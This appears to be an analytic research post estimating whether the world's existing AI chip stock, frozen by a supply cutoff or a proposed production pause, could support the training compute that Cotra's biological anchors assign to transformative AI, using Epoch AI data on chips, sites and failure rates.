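# Would a Frozen Stock of AI Chips Fall Short of What Transformative AI Requires?

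## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of artificial intelligence train their most capable models on specialised chips, and nearly all of the leading-edge ones come from a single company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). If the supply of new chips stopped, developers would have to work with the chips already in existence. Would those be enough to build transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did? The chips fall short for as long as

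compute ceiling × algorithmic progress < training requirement

The compute ceiling is the largest training run that the existing chips could support. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. The training requirement is the computation needed to train a transformative system with the methods of some stated year. Research continues after chip factories close, so algorithmic progress can keep growing during a freeze, and a stock of chips that falls short on the first day may be enough some years later.

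### The cutoff

Suppose that after some date no one receives new leading-edge AI chips, meaning those made with the most advanced manufacturing processes, but the chips that already exist keep running. This report calls the end of supply the "cutoff" and the remaining chips the "chip stock".

War or a blockade around Taiwan could cause a cutoff. The AI developer Anthropic named both among the risks to its chip supply in an October 2026 filing with the US securities regulator, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. A cutoff could also follow the loss of a supplier that nobody can soon replace, such as the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading-edge factories use. Or governments could agree to halt production. More than two dozen researchers proposed this in October 2026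 as a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, which two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

That proposal goes further than the plain cutoff, which leaves existing chips in place. Factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run finished models but are of no practical use for training new ones, and the older chips would be retired as replacements arrived. A real interruption might also be incomplete, because Huawei's Ascend chips come from a manufacturing chain separate from the one that Nvidia and other designers use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that Ascend chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. A complete cutoff is easier to reason about and gives the freeze its best chance of working.

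### Measuring a training run

A current AI model starts as a very large set of random numbers. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. To teach a model to tell dogs from cats, developers feed it a million labelled photographs, and each one shifts the model's numbers a little towards the right answer. A training run is one complete run of this process. Training a bigger model takes more computation because each example requires more arithmetic, and a harder task may add to the total by requiring more examples or longer ones.

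The unit for that arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount, as litres do. A chip's speed is a rate, like litres per minute, and is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

AI chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of their total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure is based on specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can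 differ. By this measure, the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100e when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

A small example ties these units together. Take 100,000 H100s and run them for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

No developer gets that much out of the chips, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. In one worked example, Epoch AI assumes 30 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips do 30 percent of the work they theoretically could. At that rate the 100-day run comes to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok 4's training run is the largest on public record as of July 2026. Doubling the number of chips or days would double the total, and using 16-bit instead of 8-bit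 arithmetic would roughly halve it.

Factors of two matter little here, so researchers usually talk in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²⁸ FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Headroom is the compute ceiling divided by the compute used in the largest training run so far. Because of this headroom, a cutoff would not necessarily slow the largest runs immediately. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If developers had a headroom of 100 on the day of the cutoff and kept up that pace by taking chips from other work and running them for longer, they would use it up in a little under three years.

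### Better algorithms as extra compute

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less training compute. If a certain score took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach in one year and 10²⁴ FLOP a few years later, methods have become ten times as efficient, and a developer with an unchanged set of chips can do what once took ten times as many. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. For example, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms.

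Progress on the left side of the inequality has to be counted from the base year, which is the year whose algorithms the training requirement assumes. If the requirement is for 2020 algorithms, that includes all progress since 2020, even from before the cutoff. If it is for 2026 algorithms, only progress after 2026 counts. People often confuse base years, and mixing them can shift the answer by orders of magnitude.

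It is also unclear how much of this progress would continue under a freeze on chips. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three possible sources of progress: theoretical insights that researchers can adopt quickly, methods that start to work only on larger hardware, and tests of many candidate methods, which can themselves take a lot of compute. Compute for these tests is called experiment compute, and after a cutoff it would compete with the final training run for the same stock of chips. Epoch AI tentatively leans towards the view that most progress comes from scale and testing, in which case freezing the chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

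### Transformative AI and dangerous capabilities

The definition of transformative AI comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer could obtain the compute to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI describes this as a single model that, with many copies running, would change the course of history at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra quantified the change in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), saying that the economy now doubles about every 25 years and would double every two and a half years with transformative AI.

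Cotra thinks such a model could have gaps, and be somewhat less capable than a human overall, as long as it could automate a wide variety of tasks. The definition leaves out how the system works and whether it has feelings, because she and her colleagues wanted to single out the effect on the world. She concedes that the definition lacks concreteness. Nobody can test a new model for its effect on economic growth before releasing it. This may not matter much for the estimates of compute, since Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same comparisons with the human brain under a somewhat different definition.

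A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability, defined by a developer or a public body, at which a model could enable severe harm unless someone adds safeguards. A typical example is the ability to give serious help with making a biological weapon. Transformative AI has its effect through wide deployment, with copies working across the whole economy, whereas one model and a few users might be enough for a severe attack.

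A chip shortage therefore limits transformative AI in two ways, because developers need chips both to train the model and to run all the copies. Using a dangerous capability, however, takes very few chips once the model exists. The skill may also be narrow, in which case training could take far fewer chips. So a cutoff could keep the economy well short of transformation while a small group still obtained a model able to do great damage.

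There are two main methods for estimating the training requirement for transformative AI. Cotra's method, biological anchors, starts from the computation that the human brain performs, or that evolution performed in producing it. The other extrapolates from benchmarks, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50 percent). Neither method is precise. Cotra told Filan that her model's estimates of the training requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude. With a range that wide, any compute ceiling will lie above some estimates and below others, so we can only give a probability that the chips fall short.

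The inequality is also only a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, and the proxy can fail in either direction. Several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, might together transform the economy before any single model could, so transformative AI would arrive while the inequality still held. Conversely, developers might have enough compute but lack the data or training environments. Karnofsky similarly says that it may be prohibitively hard to set up a process that gives a model a huge number of tries at a task such as scientific research.

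### Cap, delay or no effect

A cutoff can end in one of three ways for any given threshold, and the outcome may differ between transformative AI and a dangerous capability.

The cutoff has no effect if the threshold was already below the ceiling, meaning that the ceiling multiplied by the algorithmic progress made up to the day of the cutoff at least equals the training requirement. The chips for the run then already exist, though some developer must still gather enough of them and choose to use them for it. A dangerous capability may even need less compute than the largest training run already done. In that case the model exists too, and stopping chip production does not remove it.

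A delay means that the ceiling is too low on the day of the cutoff, but better algorithms make up the difference while the freeze lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the requirement is five orders of magnitude above the largest run so far, both measured in today's algorithms, and that the headroom is two orders of magnitude. Suppose also that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year. Without a cutoff, fivefold annual growth in training compute adds another 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so developers reach the requirement in a little over four years. With the cutoff, chips provide only two of the five orders of magnitude, and algorithms take six years to provide the other three.

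So the freeze in this example delays transformative AI by less than two years, even though the existing chips fell short by a factor of a thousand. This assumes that algorithms keep improving as fast as before. If the shortage of compute for experiments halves that pace, closing the gap takes twelve years, and the delay grows to nearly eight. The speed of algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips can therefore matter as much as the size of the stock.

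A cap means that nobody reaches the threshold while the freeze lasts. This could happen because algorithmic progress reaches a limit. If better algorithms can supply only two of the three missing orders of magnitude, waiting longer won't close the gap. Cotra's model sets such a limit, which varies by biological anchor. A cap could also occur because progress continues but is too slow to reach the threshold before the freeze ends.

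The freeze can also be short, so a claim that a cutoff caps AI means little without a number of years. Epoch AI estimates that building a new leading-edge chip factory from scratch takes four to five years, and a major upgrade of an existing one about two. If developers need six years to close the gap, a four-year interruption is a cap because it ends before they succeed, while a ten-year pause is only a delay because they close the gap during it. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three proponents of the hardwired pause also discuss its length, writing that it could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient.

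The ceiling would also change over a period that long. AI chips generally last several years, though Epoch AI notes that the exact lifespan is disputed. Normally, retirements barely reduce the total because new chips far outnumber old ones. After a cutoff there are no new chips, so each failure permanently lowers the ceiling, and algorithms have to make up for the lost chips as well as the original shortfall.

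## The largest training run that existing chips could support

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

run size = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

At 30 percent of peak 8-bit speed, each H100e contributes about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so 100,000 of them match the training compute of Grok 4, the largest run on record. For any 100-day run at that speed, the headroom over Grok 4 is therefore roughly the number of H100e divided by 100,000. The remaining question is how many chips one run could use.

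### One site, one developer, the whole world

The chips in a single data centre are the easiest to use for one training run, because they share a network and an operator. The largest data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI projected that it would reach about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026.

A leading developer has more than that across several sites. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this corresponds to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, based on Nvidia's sales mix and the power that each type of server draws. A second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million.

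Worldwide sales of AI chips up to the end of 2025 total roughly 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Chips used | H100e | Duration | Run size (FLOP) | Headroom over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site (Colossus 2, projected) | 1.1 million | 100 days | 6 × 10²⁷ | 11 |
| One developer (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 1.7 million | 100 days | 9 × 10²⁷ | 18 |
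| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 100 days | 1 × 10²⁹ | 200 |
| The same, with a longer run | 20 million | 300 days | 3 × 10²⁹ | 600 |
| The same, with a quarter of the chips | 5 million | 100 days | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 50 |

So the headroom is about one order of magnitude for a single site and a little over two for the world's end-2025 stock.

The longer run is more plausible after a cutoff than before one. While chips keep improving, a developer who trains for 300 days risks losing to a rival who starts later on faster hardware. A cutoff removes that risk, although a rival who starts later would still benefit from better algorithms. The smaller share, a quarter of the world's chips, is about what Google owned at the end of 2025.

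The chip counts are uncertain, but they affect the estimate of the largest possible run much less than the choice of which pool of chips to count. That choice changes the estimate by a factor of nearly 20, while most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate for the company's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, a reduction of roughly 0.7 million H100e, or less than 4 percent of the world total.

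### The stock in late 2026

All of these pools have grown since the end of 2025. The largest site that Epoch AI lists as observed is Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100e on 28 May 2026. Every later site record in the table is a projection, including the 1.1 million H100e for Colossus 2. In November 2026 Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre, which is consistent with the projection but doesn't confirm the exact size.

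Epoch AI's Cottier (2026) expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*. After that, the projected records rise quickly, to 2 million H100e at a Google site in October 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. After a cutoff, these sites would get no new chips. Their owners could still move in existing chips from elsewhere, so the capacity of the largest site might keep rising for a while even though the world total could not.

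We have to extrapolate the world stock in late 2026. The stock tripled to 20 million H100e during 2025, so about 13 million were added that year. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this pace holds throughout 2026, total sales reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September and will reach about 53 million by the end of December.

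Two figures from Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that this extrapolation is about right. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, against 2.7-fold for the world stock in the extrapolation. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026. That would be a little over a fifth of all the capacity sold in the quarter, a believable share for the second-largest supplier after Nvidia.

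OpenAI's own stock may have grown faster. Based on outside forecasts of the company's power capacity and the use of more efficient chips, Epoch AI estimates that the stock would roughly quadruple again in 2026, to about 7 million H100e by the end of the year.

| Chips used | H100e | Basis | 100-day run (FLOP) | Headroom over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus, May 2026 | 0.76 million | Observed by Epoch AI | 4 × 10²⁷ | 8 |
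| Meta Hyperion, January 2028 | 3.7 million | Epoch AI projection | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 38 |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 | 7 million | Fourfold growth in 2026 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 70 |
| World, September 2026 | 40 million | Extrapolated sales | 2 × 10²⁹ | 400 |
| World, December 2026 | 53 million | Extrapolated sales | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 540 |

These multiples probably overstate the true headroom, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and larger runs may well exist. Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Continuing the fivefold annual trend in training compute gives an informal figure of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a run in mid-2026, though this isn't an estimate for any particular model. If a run of that size has taken place, every headroom figure in both tables shrinks by a factor of five, to about two for Colossus 2 and 80 for the world stock of September 2026.

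Such a run would have been possible, since it needs about 490,000 H100e for 100 days and four sites in Epoch AI's table each had that many by the end of May 2026. Developers may therefore already be close to the largest run that one site can support. If so, nearly all of the remaining room for larger runs depends on combining sites.

### Why one run would get far fewer chips

No organisation controls close to the whole stock. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest operators of data centres, together owned 71 percent of it in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Several of the companies that train frontier models own very few chips and rent them from these operators.

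Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of what five leading developers were using at the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. If the five had pooled their chips, they would have had 6.1 million H100e, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than a third of the figure calculated from the world total. The world's other chips were doing work such as recommending posts and advertisements, running openly available models, and serving cloud companies' customers.

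A government could combine more chips than any company, but it too would be limited to those within its borders. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI. At that share, the United States would have roughly 14 million H100e of the end-2025 stock. If the US government requisitioned all of it, it could train a model with about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

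Training competes with other uses of a company's compute. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

Suppose OpenAI gave half of its research and development compute to one final run, which is more generous than its 2024 pattern. The run would use a quarter of the company's chips and reach about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, between four and five times the size of Grok 4. To reach the full 9 × 10²⁷, OpenAI would have to switch off ChatGPT and stop its experiments for more than three months. Some of the compute behind its products isn't even OpenAI's to redirect, because Microsoft runs OpenAI models on chips of its own. (Epoch AI leaves those chips out of the 1.74 million.)

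#### Linking sites

The chips are also in different places. At the end of 2025, the four largest sites that Epoch AI's table links to OpenAI had about 370,000, 250,000, 210,000 and 150,000 H100e. OpenAI shared two of them with Microsoft, so it had at most about 980,000 H100e across the four. A run on all of OpenAI's chips would therefore have had to span more than four sites.

The same problem is much bigger worldwide. At the end of May 2026, the ten largest sites in the table had a total of about 4.4 million H100e, enough for a training run of 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Each additional site adds less compute. Epoch AI had to track 86 sites to cover an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute.

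The difficulty of training one model across many sites depends on how much data the sites have to exchange. In each training step, the chips process a batch of examples, work out how every parameter (every number in the model) should change, average those changes over the whole batch, and apply the result. Every chip needs the updated parameters before it can start the next step. Inside a data centre, short and very fast links carry this traffic. If each site holds a full copy of the model, the links between sites only have to carry the averaged changes, but that is still a lot of data.

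This estimate of the bandwidth needed between sites uses invented but reasonable numbers. If a model has 10 trillion parameters and the change to each takes up two bytes, each site has to send about 20 terabytes per step. If the run takes a million steps in 100 days, a step lasts 8.6 seconds, and the connection has to carry nearly 19 terabits per second in each direction. A pair of modern optical fibres can carry traffic of that order, so a developer could buy enough capacity for a handful of sites. Distance adds little to the length of a step, because light crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds.

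Developers can also have the sites exchange changes less often. If each site trains its own copy of the model for 100 steps before all the sites merge their results, the traffic in this example falls to under 0.2 terabits per second. But the copies drift apart between merges, so the run may get less improvement out of each FLOP.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to the results, is even easier to spread across distant sites. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and the chips that do this need an updated copy of the model only occasionally and send back mostly text. A run with a large share of reinforcement learning could therefore use distant sites more efficiently than one that learns mainly from existing data.

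The network links between sites don't rule out a training run across several of them. For one developer with five or ten sites, the obstacle looks more like cost and engineering than physics. I am much less confident that a run would work across a hundred sites with different owners, different chips and networks that nobody designed to work together.

#### Batch size and latency

A very large run faces another limit even if all its chips are in one place. A 100-day run on 20 million H100e has to keep 200 times as many chips busy as one on 100,000. One way to do this is to use larger batches, which work well up to a point because averaging over more examples gives a more reliable correction to the model. Past that point, the extra examples mostly repeat information already in the batch, and doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps.

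The alternative is to keep the batch the same and give each chip a smaller piece of every step. The chips then spend more time exchanging partial results. Adding chips also can't shorten a step below a minimum time, because the layers of a model have to run one after another, first forwards and then backwards, and each handover between chips takes time. A larger model eases the problem, since it has more arithmetic to share within each layer, and a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would presumably train a larger model.

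Utilisation therefore tends to fall as runs grow, so 30 percent is a more optimistic assumption for 20 million H100e than for one million. At 10 percent utilisation, the world's end-2025 stock would provide about 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly what the five leading developers could get from their own chips at 30 percent.

For these reasons, 10²⁹ FLOP is an upper bound on what the end-2025 stock could do in 100 days. To get near it, a state or alliance of states would have to seize chips from rival companies, shut down their services and connect well over a hundred sites. A single developer would have been limited to less than 10²⁸ FLOP.

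### How the ceiling moves after a cutoff

#### Chips still in boxes

On the day of a cutoff, some chips have left the factory but aren't running yet. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the final customer has the chips, which lengthens the delay between a recorded sale and a running chip. Epoch AI assumes a total lag of half a quarter to two quarters.

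The lag between sale and operation matters because sales grow so fast that the last few months account for a large part of the total. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and only about 12 million if it was two. After a cutoff on that date, the working stock would still have grown by 25 percent over three months in the first case, and by 67 percent over six months in the second. The ceilings for the world stock in the tables already include the chips that were sold but not yet running.

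Operators would need enough electricity to run the existing chips. Epoch AI notes that chips sit in warehouses when the grid can't supply it. A cutoff would ease that shortage over time, because power plants and data centres already under construction would no longer have to serve new chips.

#### More from the same chips

Developers could also raise the ceiling by using fewer bits for each number, since halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. This has contributed to past growth, but according to Epoch AI, the common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. Moving an entire run from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could therefore at most double the speed, and probably only once.

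The actual gain would be smaller, because only chips with circuits for fast 4-bit arithmetic run faster in that format, and nobody can add those circuits to older chips after a cutoff. If half of the stock had them, the ceiling would rise by 50 percent. Some parts of training also may not work with such coarse numbers.

Better utilisation would raise the ceiling by a similar amount. Going from 30 to 45 percent would multiply it by 1.5, and even perfect utilisation, which nobody can achieve, would multiply it by only 3.3. Part of the loss comes from chips that aren't working at all. Epoch AI reports that average power use in large AI data centres is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

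A full doubling from 4-bit arithmetic and a rise to 45 percent utilisation would together triple the ceiling, a useful but limited gain of about half an order of magnitude.

#### Chips that fail

It is surprisingly uncertain how quickly chip failures would shrink the largest training run that existing chips could support. Epoch AI says the typical lifespan of Nvidia's AI chips is likely three to six years, but this is an assumption for deciding how far back to count sales, not a measured failure rate.

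Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. This figure doesn't measure how long chips last. Developers stop using old chips for frontier training because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt, even if the old ones still work perfectly. That reason would no longer apply after a cutoff, because there would be no newer chips.

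If chips fail at random, so that the same share of the survivors breaks down each year, an average life of six years means losing about 15 percent a year, and one of three years means losing about 28 percent. If we start from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and ignore any gains from better use of the chips, the ceiling declines at these rates as follows.

| Years after the cutoff | H100e left, six-year average life | Ceiling (FLOP) | H100e left, three-year average life | Ceiling (FLOP) |
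|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 20 million | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 | 17 million | 8.7 × 10²⁸ | 14 million | 7.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2 | 14 million | 7.4 × 10²⁸ | 10 million | 5.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 3 | 12 million | 6.2 × 10²⁸ | 7.4 million | 3.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 4 | 10 million | 5.3 × 10²⁸ | 5.3 million | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 8.7 million | 4.5 × 10²⁸ | 3.8 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |

After five years, the largest training run the chips could support has shrunk by a factor of 2.3 in the better case and 5.3 in the worse one, which is still less than one order of magnitude.

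The stock would decline very differently if chips wore out at a fixed age. If they lasted exactly six years, every chip sold in 2025 would still work at the end of 2030, and two thirds of the stock would be left, but none would remain a year later. If they lasted exactly three years, the whole stock would be gone by the end of 2028, and a cutoff would end large-scale training even without the limits on run size.

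That last possibility seems unlikely. Epoch AI thinks that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier, now about three years old or older, are still in service. Owners would also have much stronger reasons to keep chips working after a cutoff than they do today. They could run them cooler and slower, take working parts from broken servers, and replace fans, cables and power supplies, which don't come from leading-edge factories. The six-year column may therefore be closer to what would happen, but this is a guess because there is no good data on old chips under heavy use.

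### Why the date of the cutoff matters

Each year that passes before the chip stock is frozen increases the largest possible training run far more than a year of chip failures reduces it. Quarterly additions to the stock have grown more slowly since 2023, when they rose about sixfold in a year. But at the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, additions still double every nine months.

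If that rate continues, the total sold will grow from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 53 million at the end of 2026, 137 million at the end of 2027 and 345 million at the end of 2028. The 100-day ceilings for those dates are 1.0 × 10²⁹, 2.7 × 10²⁹, 7 × 10²⁹ and 1.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Delaying the freeze by a year therefore multiplies the ceiling by about 2.6, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Delaying it by two years raises the ceiling nearly sevenfold, which would more than offset five years of chip failures even if chips lasted only three years on average.

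The later figures could easily be too high. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Money is a more basic constraint. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of world economic output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. But the largest possible training run would still grow even if chip production growth slowed a great deal. If additions stayed at their 2026 level, the stock would grow by more than 60 percent in 2027.

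If the cutoff came later, the chips would also be concentrated among fewer developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates the trend with two developers that start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. The largest training run one developer can do is now more than an order of magnitude smaller than what the whole stock could support, but that gap would then nearly close.

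Headroom is shrinking even as the ceiling rises, because the largest run is growing faster than the stock of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the world's chips could have supported a run about 90 times the largest one at the end of 2025, but only about 50 times at the end of 2026 and 13 times at the end of 2028. A cutoff in 2028 would leave developers with a ceiling nearly 20 times as high as a cutoff in 2025 would, but at their current pace they would reach it in about a year and a half instead of almost three years.

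## Training compute requirements from biological anchors

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so it gives a rough idea of how much computation such a system needs. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model from the computation it took to "train" a brain. That amount depends, for instance, on whether one counts a single lifetime or the whole of evolution. Cotra made six estimates, called the biological anchors, and gave each a probability. All six assume the algorithms of 2020.

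### From the brain's speed to a training run

Three of the anchors, to which Cotra gives a combined 65 percent of the probability, start from the brain's computing speed. She puts it at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly half the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. She assumes a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because 2020 network designs were probably less efficient than the brain.

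The seconds here are subjective seconds. Each is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading. A model that reads a thousand times as fast as a person gets through a thousand subjective seconds in every real second.

Cotra next estimates the model's size. In a typical network, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP per input, and a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. Dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. This is slightly below the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain and about 1,700 times the number of parameters in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

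Bigger models need more training examples. Cotra estimates the number of examples as 1,700 × P⁰·⁸, where P is the number of parameters, based on how existing models scale. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, this gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.

How long is one example? That depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. If the task is to predict the next word, a second may be enough. If it is to run a company well, the result may not be clear for years. The compute for the whole run is then

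training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length in seconds × number of examples

With a horizon of 32 seconds, the estimated training compute is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP. This estimate rises in proportion to the horizon.

Cotra considers every horizon from one second to about 32 years plausible, so she splits the range into three classes and treats each as a separate anchor. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from 17 minutes to 12 days, and long ones from 12 days to 32 years. She also combines probability distributions instead of multiplying single best guesses. Her medians are lower than the simple product above by a factor of about 20 for short horizons and 2 for long ones.

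### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000 because the models of 2020 learned far less efficiently than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play. She also rules out amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020, reasoning that if so little were enough, somebody would have built a transformative model, or at least a very profitable one. The resulting median is 10²⁸ FLOP.

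The genome anchor keeps the model's speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for brains, a much smaller space than all possible brains. Its horizon is between 1 and 32 years, comparable to a generation. Cotra is sceptical because, by the same reasoning, a few million dollars of compute should have been enough in 2020 to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person, and nobody had such a model.

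For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation all nervous systems perform per second. She assumes a population of 10²¹ ancestors, the average one being something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
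|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of the six is enough | Higher still | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement, and she says other people's intuitions may reasonably differ. Some later summaries have different numbers. Epoch AI's 2022 summary puts the short-horizon median at 10³², with a weight of 15 percent, and the long-horizon median at 10³⁷, with a weight of 20 percent.

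### Where the ceiling falls

The world's end-2025 chip stock could support a training run of at most about 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. In raw FLOP, that is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, but a hundred times too small for the short-horizon anchor and 300,000 times too small for the medium-horizon one.

This comparison mixes base years. We convert a 2026 training run into 2020 FLOP by multiplying its compute by the gain from six years of algorithmic progress, so the result depends heavily on the annual rate of improvement. Cotra assumed roughly 1.3 times a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 3 times a year, which makes 2026 algorithms 729 times as efficient as those of 2020. At 6 times a year, they would be about 47,000 times as efficient.

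The medians don't show how widely each anchor's probability is spread, so estimating how much of Cotra's probability lies below a given run size requires an assumption about that spread. The shares in the next table are estimates that assume each anchor's probability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three to four orders of magnitude. That width roughly fits Cotra's remark that excluding affordable amounts of compute removed about 10 percent of the short-horizon distribution.

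| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | World stock, in 2020 FLOP | Cotra's probability below it | One developer, in 2020 FLOP | Cotra's probability below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw FLOP) | 1 × 10²⁹ | 12% | 9 × 10²⁷ | 8% |
| 1.3 times a year | 5 × 10²⁹ | 15% | 4 × 10²⁸ | 10% |
| 3 times a year | 7 × 10³¹ | 27% | 7 × 10³⁰ | 20% |
| 6 times a year | 5 × 10³³ | 40% | 4 × 10³² | 32% |

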